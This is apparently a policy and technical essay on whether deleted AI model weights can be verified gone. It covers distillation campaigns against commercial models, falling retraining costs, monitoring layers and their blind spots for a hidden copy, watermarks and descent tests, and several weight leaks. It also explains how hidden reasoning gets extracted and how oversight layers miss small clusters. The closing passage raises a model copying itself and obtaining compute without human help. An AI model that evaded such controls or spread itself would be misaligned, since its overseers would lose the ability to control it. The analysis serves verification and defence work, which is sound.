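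At Amodo's estimated speed, wiping the memory every three days would take up about 1% of the cluster's time. Wiping disks for 17 hours each time would take up nearly a quarter. It would therefore be better to keep most storage outside the area the prover wipes, behind a monitored connection. Amodo plans to study such designs, as well as wipes that cover only part of a system at a time.

The prover could wipe one part of a data centre while the rest kept working. Cankaya leaves the size of each isolated unit to negotiation, so the parties could choose a group of racks with no unmonitored connection to racks outside it. Larger groups would suit large models and training runs better, but more machines would have to stop at once.

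## Getting the capability back without the original weights

A developer could keep its promise about the original file, pass every test described so far, and still end up with a model much like the one it deleted. It could train a second model on the first one's outputs (distillation) or train a new one from scratch.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, the original model is the teacher and the new one is the student. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token i a probability pᵢ, and the student gives it a probability qᵢ. If the people training the student can see all the teacher's probabilities, they can use this loss:

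L = −Σ pᵢ × log qᵢ

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives "mat" 60%, "rug" 30% and "floor" 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. With natural logarithms, L is 0.99, and a perfect match would lower it to 0.90. The student learns that "mat" is the best word, "rug" is a reasonable alternative and "floor" is a poor one.

Customers of a commercial model usually see only the text. If the teacher wrote the token y, the loss is simply

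L = −log q_y

For "mat", this is −log 0.4, or 0.92. Training then pushes the student towards "mat" and gives it no information about how "rug" compares with "floor". Over many samples, however, the teacher writes "rug" 30% of the time, so the average loss from text alone equals the loss from full probabilities. The student can therefore learn the same probabilities from text, but it needs many more examples. Maxim AI's *Is AI Distillation Theft or Just How Knowledge Evolves?* calls what the student gets from text "the shadow of the model's reasoning", which is a little too strong.

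### How much ability passes over

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, which has 671 billion weights. It also released smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The table compares three of these smaller models with R1.

| Test | R1 (teacher) | 32 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
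| Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 72.6% | 55.5% | 28.9% |
| Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 62.1% | 49.1% | 33.8% |
| Programming problems | 65.9% | 57.2% | 37.6% | 16.9% |

The largest of these students kept 87% to 91% of R1's scores with about a twentieth of the weights. The smallest scored little better on the science questions than the 25% expected from guessing. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight model by trial and error, without examples from R1, and it scored only 47% on the mathematics.

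A few examples can be enough to teach a model a narrow skill. Early in 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere trained a 32-billion-weight model called s1 on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Its score on the same mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, a gain of seven correct answers on a test of only 30 questions.

These students started as capable models already trained on trillions of tokens of text. The examples mostly taught them to reason at length before answering. The tests also favour that skill and don't measure how well a student would recall obscure facts or carry out a long task with tools.

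A more recent experiment suggests that the teacher's reasoning is especially valuable. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work, those that saw the teacher's exact reasoning did better than those that saw only summaries.

### The allegations against six Chinese companies

The broadest public accusation of distillation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory issued in September by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used a grey market of resellers to get around regional restrictions,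 and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. They also say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

American developers had already made similar accusations. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google also reported attacks that month, and one attack on Google's Gemini involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. In April, a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The largest figure is from Anthropic, which attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according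 to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

Anthropic has explained more of its evidence than the agencies have. It linked accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and details attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also watched MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The underlying records are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check them.

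The agencies' accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills involved but include no logs or sample prompts. Some of the listed models are also hard to reconcile with the dates. The agencies say DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and other models to train R1 and the earlier V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, before Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 existed, and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until that September, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use.

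They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which was released in July. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) separately mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. But Fable 5 had been available for a few weeks at most when K3 came out, so its outputs could have shaped only the last stage of K3's training.

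The main public replies came from the Chinese government. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry said that the accusations had no legal basis, that distillation is a common and neutral technique, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In much of its reply, the ministry disputed whether the practice is wrong, and it didn't address the fraudulent accounts.

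At least some of these companies likely collected Claude's outputs on a large scale. The evidence is weaker for the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of how the companies develop models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are very few for training a language model, although nobody knows how much use went undetected. Even 100 billion tokens would be under 1% of the 13 trillion that GPT-4 reportedly trained on. A small amount of data can still matter a lot in the later rounds of training, as s1 showed, but a company needs a strong model of its own first.

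### Why extraction differs from theft

Distillers usually reach a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. They never hold the weights. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the people behind one campaign got the model to reproduce reasoning that OpenAI normally hides, without breaking its encryption or compromising a database.

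A thief with the weights has the complete original model, can see all its probabilities, and can run it for as long as they like without the developer knowing. A distiller has only a collection of the model's answers, and must supply a student model and train it on them. The developer can also cut off the distiller's access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a 90% to 99% reduction in the data that distillers harvest, though Anthropic can measure only the harvesting it detects.

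Distillation therefore doesn't break a pledge of non-transfer, and the methods for checking such a pledge would not detect it. If the 800,000 examples used to train the models distilled from R1 averaged 5,000 tokens, at 2 bytes per token they would total 8 gigabytes. That fits within one day's traffic under the 10-gigabyte cap in the earlier example, and is far below the 71 gigabytes of a compressed copy of the weights. Replaying the answers would not detect distillation either, because the model did produce them.

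Developers can make their models' answers less useful for training. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) divides such defences into altering the text, planting misleading data in it, and withholding information. The US agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. OpenAI has concentrated on withholding the model's reasoning. According to O’Shei, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning because it often contains the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

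None of these defences works against the developer. Before deleting a model, a developer can record its full probabilities and hidden reasoning on as many prompts as it likes, or train a student model. Deleting the original model prevents anyone from collecting more answers, but those already recorded remain useful.

### Retraining as costs fall

Someone who retrains a model from scratch needs nothing from the original, and the price keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods. If the first run cost C₀ and training becomes g times more efficient each year, a model of the same ability n years later costs

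C(n) = C₀ / gⁿ

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect AI know-how, puts g at roughly 3. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table applies the formula to a run that cost $100 million and includes 10 as an intermediate value of g.

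| Years later | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 million | $10 million | $1.7 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $1 million | $28,000 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $100,000 | $460 |
| 5 | $410,000 | $1,000 | 13 cents |

The 13-cent figure is not credible, which is a good reason not to extend the fastest estimate over several years. But even at the slowest rate, a small company could afford, in about five years, a training run that only a large company or a state can afford now. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

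The estimates probably differ so much because they measure different things. For example, studies can use different tests to decide whether two models perform equally well. Some recent methods, such as training a model to reason at length, raise mathematics scores far more than they improve prediction of ordinary text, so a study of problem-solving will find faster progress than a study of text prediction. These methods can also move costs from training to inference, since a model that was cheaper to train may match a more expensive one by reasoning for longer.

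Estimates of how fast training gets cheaper also depend on whose costs a study compares. A developer catching up with a rival can copy published techniques and train on the rival's outputs (distillation), so its costs fall faster than those of a developer at the frontier. Estimates based on developers who are catching up may therefore include some of the benefit of distillation. Without access to the original model's outputs, retraining would probably get cheaper more slowly than the highest estimates imply.

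Efficiency gains also make secret training harder to rule out. In the earlier example, a data centre had 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days, and inspectors could not account for 16 million of them. Suppose the deleted model had needed all 216 million. If training became 3 times more efficient each year, 16 million would be enough to retrain it after about 2.4 years. If it became 60 times more efficient each year, 16 million would be enough after about 8 months. Inspectors would therefore have to keep reducing the amount of computing they couldn't account for.

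### How much time deletion buys

Deleting a model delays the return of its abilities, and the length of the delay depends heavily on what the developer keeps. A developer that still has the original code, data, chips and staff could repeat a 90-day training run in about 90 days. If it also kept the model's outputs and had another strong model to train on them, it might recover much of the ability in days. For example, s1 was made by fine-tuning an existing model on another model's outputs, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. A developer that kept none of these resources would also have to repeat the research, which could take years.

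The delay also depends on whether research continues. If efficiency stopped improving, g would be 1 and the $100 million run would still cost $100 million in five years. Barnett argues that governments would need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so other states might also notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret programme. Monitoring researchers would help much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

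Know-how is also harder to contain than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that it can leak through a casual chat or a conference talk. They identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain it. A pledge could require a developer to destroy its written training recipe, but it could not make the developer's engineers forget what they know.

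### Whether a weaker copy still matters

Deletion may still achieve its purpose if the new model is weaker than the original. The models distilled from R1 lost some of its ability. If a model is dangerous only because of an ability at the very edge of what is possible, distilling it might not produce another dangerous model for some time. Distillers who use an API also can't collect answers that the developer's filters block, such as detailed help with biological weapons.

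Retraining might not restore every feature of the original model. If someone had tampered with the training data to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it receives a secret signal, retraining on clean data would not bring the backdoor back. Retraining can also be compatible with a deletion order. If a regulator ordered a company to delete a face-recognition model because it had been trained on people's photos without their permission, training a new model on lawful photos would not defeat the order. Distilling a student from the old model would defeat it, at least in part, because the student would still benefit from the unlawful photos.

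The argument is much less convincing when the danger comes from a model's general ability. A student model can be dangerous without matching its teacher, and it may lack the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic says that companies have released distilled models close to the frontier without comparably strong safeguards, and it accuses Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in making that case, but the risk is real because training on a model's answers doesn't copy the filters around it, and a distiller can leave refusals out of the training examples.

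A retrained model could easily be stronger than the original. If a dollar spent on training buys 3 times as much each year, $100 million spent a year after the original run buys as much as $300 million would have during it. If two states destroyed a dangerous model but allowed each other to continue research and large training runs, either could probably have a better one within a year or two.

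## What can still be verified once weights exist

Nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone, and a developer can often rebuild much of what it deleted. A verifier can still try to control how people use models, but this is harder than controlling training because a finished model runs on a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it.

### Why use is harder to control than training

This gap is central to Barnett's case for never training the most dangerous models. Barnett's argument runs roughly as follows:

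1. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, and governments can find and watch clusters of that size.
2. Running the finished model takes only a few chips.
3. Nobody can rule out a hidden copy of the weights.
4. To stop people using a forbidden model, governments would therefore have to monitor every cluster big enough to run it, including very small ones.

Barnett's institute favours a halt to the development of more powerful AI, but a reader who opposes one can still check each premise.

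Suppose a country has a million AI chips and inspectors lose track of 5,000 of them. That is half of Barnett's lower figure for a training run, so a limit on training would probably still hold. But the same 5,000 chips, split into servers of eight, could run a hidden copy of the model in 625 places.

The first premise is true today because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett expects it to become less true as smugglers move chips, militaries refuse inspections, and developers learn to train one model across many small clusters.

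If anything, the problem is worse than the second premise suggests. An ordinary server with enough memory can run even a model like Qwen3.8 without any AI chips, so a system that monitored only AI chips would not detect it. The model would run slowly, but at five tokens per second it would still generate about 430,000 tokens a day, or roughly 320,000 words.

The gap between training and use could narrow. Recent models give better answers when they reason for longer, so running a stolen model at its full capability may take a large cluster, which inspectors would probably be watching already. Barnett accepts that the sharp distinction between training and inference reflects current methods and might not last.

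### How much a hidden copy is worth

The number of chips limits how many instances of a model can run at once. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second and each AI agent generates 50, a server with eight chips can run 320 agents at once, while a data centre with 200,000 chips could run 8 million. A state with one hidden server could not replace its workforce with AI or give every soldier an assistant.

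Some harms need far fewer instances. A few hundred capable agents might be enough to carry out a cyberattack or help design a weapon. AI research falls in between. Barnett worries that a model able to automate research could find more efficient training methods through inference alone. It would probably still need chips to test its ideas, so running on a single server would slow it down, but the methods it found could make the next secret training run much smaller.

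A hidden copy also loses value while others keep improving their models. After two years of rapid progress, it might be worse than the models on public sale, and other countries could use newer models to defend themselves.

A secret copy of a model would keep its value if AI development halted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from Barnett's institute, would stop the development of more powerful AI for as long as necessary, potentially for decades. If states destroyed their best models and then stopped building new ones, a state that secretly kept a copy could have the world's strongest model throughout the halt. Combining deletion with a halt therefore gives states a larger reward for cheating than either measure alone.

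The cheater would have to use its copy carefully, since a run of unexplained inventions or unusually skilful cyberattacks would attract attention. But a state might keep the copy unused as insurance.

### An agreement that leaves existing models alone

The draft treaty mostly avoids this problem because it lets people keep using existing models. If everyone may use a model, a secret copy gives its owner no advantage, so inspectors don't need to look for one. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the withdrawn US export rule, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

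Better algorithms can also improve AI, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research into them as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough to make interviews practical. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

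This is the best way around the deletion problem, but it works only if the agreement starts before anyone trains a model that is too dangerous to keep. Scher and colleagues thought their proposal would have been technically sufficient in 2025 and warned that further progress would weaken it. Rivals might also insist that a company delete an unreleased model, because a secret copy of a model that nobody else can use would be valuable.

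The draft's limit on unmonitored hardware is sensible for preventing large training runs, but containing a forbidden model would require a much lower one. Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. But 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory between them, enough to run the 1-terabyte model from earlier examples. The 340-gigabyte version of Kimi K2.5 that Lee and colleagues' compression makes possible would fit on five. To keep that version off unmonitored hardware, the limit would have to be four chips, worth about $125,000, and inspectors would have to monitor every standard eight-chip server in universities, hospitals and small companies.

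A memory limit would suit this purpose better than a limit on computing power, because memory determines whether a model fits. Barnett mentions a memory limit as a defence against training spread across many small clusters.

### Six ways to check, and what they miss

The most detailed plan for verifying rules about AI computing is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification and concludes, fairly optimistically, that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself and that the others would cover its weaknesses.

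But the plan covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The table describes how well each layer would work if the target were much smaller.

| Layer | How it works | Could it expose a copy on one undeclared server? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their work for confidential analysis | Only if the server's chips have the features and the verifier can read the record |
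| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and check it against declared work | No, because nobody would have fitted one |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate how much computing took place | No, for the same reason |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Yes, if someone who knows about the copy reports it |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Yes, if they question someone who knows and that person gives it away |
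| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Yes, if they have a source or know where to look |

A verifier looking for a hidden copy would have to rely mostly on the last three layers. These layers are also the closest to ready because they need little new technology. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers improve them substantially.

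How well informants work depends on how many people know the secret. If each of n people has a chance q of revealing it in any year, independently of the others, it lasts y years with probability

(1 − q)ⁿʸ

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of exposing it in any given year. A secret training project with 200 staff would then have about a 2 in a billion chance of staying hidden for five years. A hidden copy of the weights would have a 36% chance if ten people knew about it, and a 74% chance if only three did. A small group's real chances of keeping the secret are probably higher, because a government would choose its most loyal people and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues likewise say that the value of whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

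An employee with a grudge could also report a hidden copy that doesn't exist, and an honest state would have no way to disprove it. Inspectors would need to look for supporting evidence, such as a purchase record or a second witness, before treating a report as a violation. Interviews can also mislead inspectors, since some people lie well. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, but their evidence is hard for third countries to check.

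### Keeping, deleting or restricting

States that already have a model they consider too dangerous would have three main options, which they could combine.

| Option | What a verifier can check | What a cheating state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model at a guarded site | The declared copy stays there and runs only as agreed | Expel the inspectors and use the model, or use a hidden copy |
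| Delete it in front of inspectors and keep monitoring | The declared copies are gone, and known data centres are not running the model | Use a hidden copy on unmonitored hardware |
| Allow chips to run only approved models | The chips under control are running models on the list | Use a hidden copy on older chips or ones it has tampered with |

Keeping the model makes most sense if it is very useful and the main danger is misuse by criminals. A state that can still use the model under supervision also has less reason to hide a copy. However, the state could later change its mind and seize the guarded model. It could then have the model running the same day, unless doing so requires a rival's share of the key, whereas a country that has dismantled its nuclear weapons needs months or years to rebuild them.

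If witnessed deletion really destroys every copy of a model's weights, the state would have to train the model again to use it, and inspectors who kept monitoring its chips would have some chance of detecting the training.

Controlling what chips may run is the only option that would make a hidden copy less useful without anyone having to find it. Barnett describes two versions. Monitors could look for forbidden kinds of work, such as designing biological weapons. This would let people run any model, but monitors might have to inspect their activity closely. Alternatively, the chips could run only models on an approved list, which is simpler to check, but somebody would have to approve every customer's fine-tuned version. If states trusted neither method, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but that would stop all the work the chips were doing.

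If two rival states agree that a model is too dangerous to exist, the best combination is probably witnessed deletion followed by an approved list at all large data centres. That would prevent mass use of a hidden copy, which needs those data centres, but a small team could still run the copy on one server, so the states would still need informants and intelligence.

### Marking weights so that a leak can be traced

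An inspector who finds a suspicious model needs to know whether it is a copy of the forbidden one. A hash won't match if somebody has changed the file. One solution is a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a particular copy. Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit watermark that can record when and where a copy was made.

In simplified form, hiding one bit works like this. Software chooses R weights at random and nudges each one up or down by a small amount γ, following a secret pattern. To read the bit, it multiplies each of those weights by +1 or −1 according to the pattern and adds up the results. In an unmarked model, the positive and negative values mostly cancel, leaving a total of about σ√R, where σ is the typical size of a weight. In a marked model, the nudges all count in the same direction and add γR. Brown and colleagues set

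γ = 6σ/√R

so the nudges add 6σ√R, six times the random total. If R is 10,000 and σ is 0.02, each nudge is only 0.0012, but together they add 12 to a total that would otherwise be around 2.

Researchers put a mark in one layer of a model by making small changes to its weights, chosen so that further training was unlikely to disturb them. They then trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the mark's raw bits were wrong afterward, and extra check bits in the mark made it possible to correct these errors and recover all 128 bits. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second.

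Developers should probably use the method because it takes few resources, but the test of it was easy. Brown and colleagues used at least 50 million tokens to repair their compressed models, far more than the test's 1.2 million. The test also didn't cover whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it.

Watermarks are most useful for licensed models, because a developer can give each customer a differently marked copy. If one leaks, the mark shows whose copy it was. Two customers who compared their copies could see where the weights differed, and might use that to damage both marks. A rival state would learn much less from a watermark, because the developer had the weights before marking them and can keep an unmarked copy.

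### Testing whether one model descends from another

A second approach needs no change to the weights. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise from pictures. Such a model is usually slightly better at restoring pictures it saw in training than similar pictures it has never seen. A model made by altering stolen weights should keep some of that advantage.

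1. The owner keeps part of its training data secret, as evidence.
2. The verifier adds noise to each secret picture at 50 randomly chosen strengths and has the suspect model restore it.
3. For each restored picture, software calculates the average squared difference from the original. It summarises the 50 results with a low value, the 25th percentile, because the advantage shows most clearly where restoration works well.
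4. A picture counts as a hit if its score is better than a threshold that only a small, known share of unseen pictures would beat.
5. The verifier checks whether there are too many hits to be chance, and whether the suspect also differs clearly from unrelated public models.

Suppose there are 5,000 secret pictures and 1% of unseen pictures would beat the threshold. An unrelated model should get about 50 hits. If the suspect gets 100, the probability of that by chance is less than one in a billion. Jiang and colleagues require both checks in the last step to reach a probability below one in a million. They report that the test stays stable when a thief trains the model further or slightly alters its weights.

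If the test's assumptions hold, the risk of a fluke is one in a million. The risk of accusing the wrong developer is higher, because an independent model might have trained on the same pictures. A dishonest accuser could also choose pictures that it knew the suspect had used. Owners should therefore use pictures that are not available anywhere else and register a hash of the secret set before any dispute.

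The test covers only image generators. A version for language models could check how well the suspect model predicts secret passages from the training text, but its error rates would have to be measured separately. Language models are often trained on a passage only once or a few times, so the signal might be weaker.

The verifier needs the suspect model's weights to use either the watermark or the descent test. A court could order a company to hand them over, but a foreign army would refuse. A match with a copy found outside the agreed boundary would show that a claim of non-transfer was false. Finding no match would only clear the models tested, and neither method helps to find a copy stored on an offline disk.

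### Three leaks

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta defended how it released the models, while acknowledging that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". It sent takedown notices to some websites, but people had already made copies and could keep sharing them.

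In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak, but it didn't undo the release. Mensch didn't demand the file's removal and suggested that the poster might consider giving credit. Other users expanded the compressed weights and merged them with other models, so modified versions soon circulated alongside copies of the leaked file.

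The most recent case involves Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for other businesses. On October 6, 2026, it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first notice, the company said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). In a November 9 update, it said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*).

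In the meantime, on October 24, an attacker had reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them, as Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the early October breach, not to this one. The first notice therefore did not include them, even though it described the breach in which they were involved. The notice may still have been honest, because "no evidence of access" described what investigators had found so far.

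Incomplete weights are often useless, but not always. If a customer has fine-tuned a published model, a thief who steals half of the new weights could take the other half from the published model and might get a working model that is partly fine-tuned.

Customers had to rely on what Fireworks told them. *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), a notice from Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, shows how quickly that information changed. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion about stolen data that turned out to be artificial test data. Notion deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks on November 4. Two days later, Fireworks warned that the attackers might also have customer data, and the stolen data was eventually found to include transcripts of customers' AI chats. This data was not model weights, but a customer could likewise delete a model after attackers had copied it.

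### Published weights

If a developer shares weights with a small group and one member leaks them, the authorities may be able to find the other recipients and limit the spread. Barnett thinks this might work, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made more copies.

Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K3. It can stop offering the model on its own website, but it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded, add new safeguards to them or find out who has them. A watermark in the published file would be the same in every copy, so it could show that a later model came from K3 but not which user had made it.

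Anyone who wants to prevent a dangerous model from spreading this way has to test it before publication. Afterwards, governments could only restrict the hardware that runs it, and Barnett thinks a dangerous model would very likely fit on a cluster too small to monitor.

A future model might also be able to copy itself to new computers and obtain computing power without human help. If such a model were dangerous, stopping it could require extreme measures. Barnett cites a RAND report that examines shutting down the internet and destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Barnett doubts that even these measures would be enough, partly because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.
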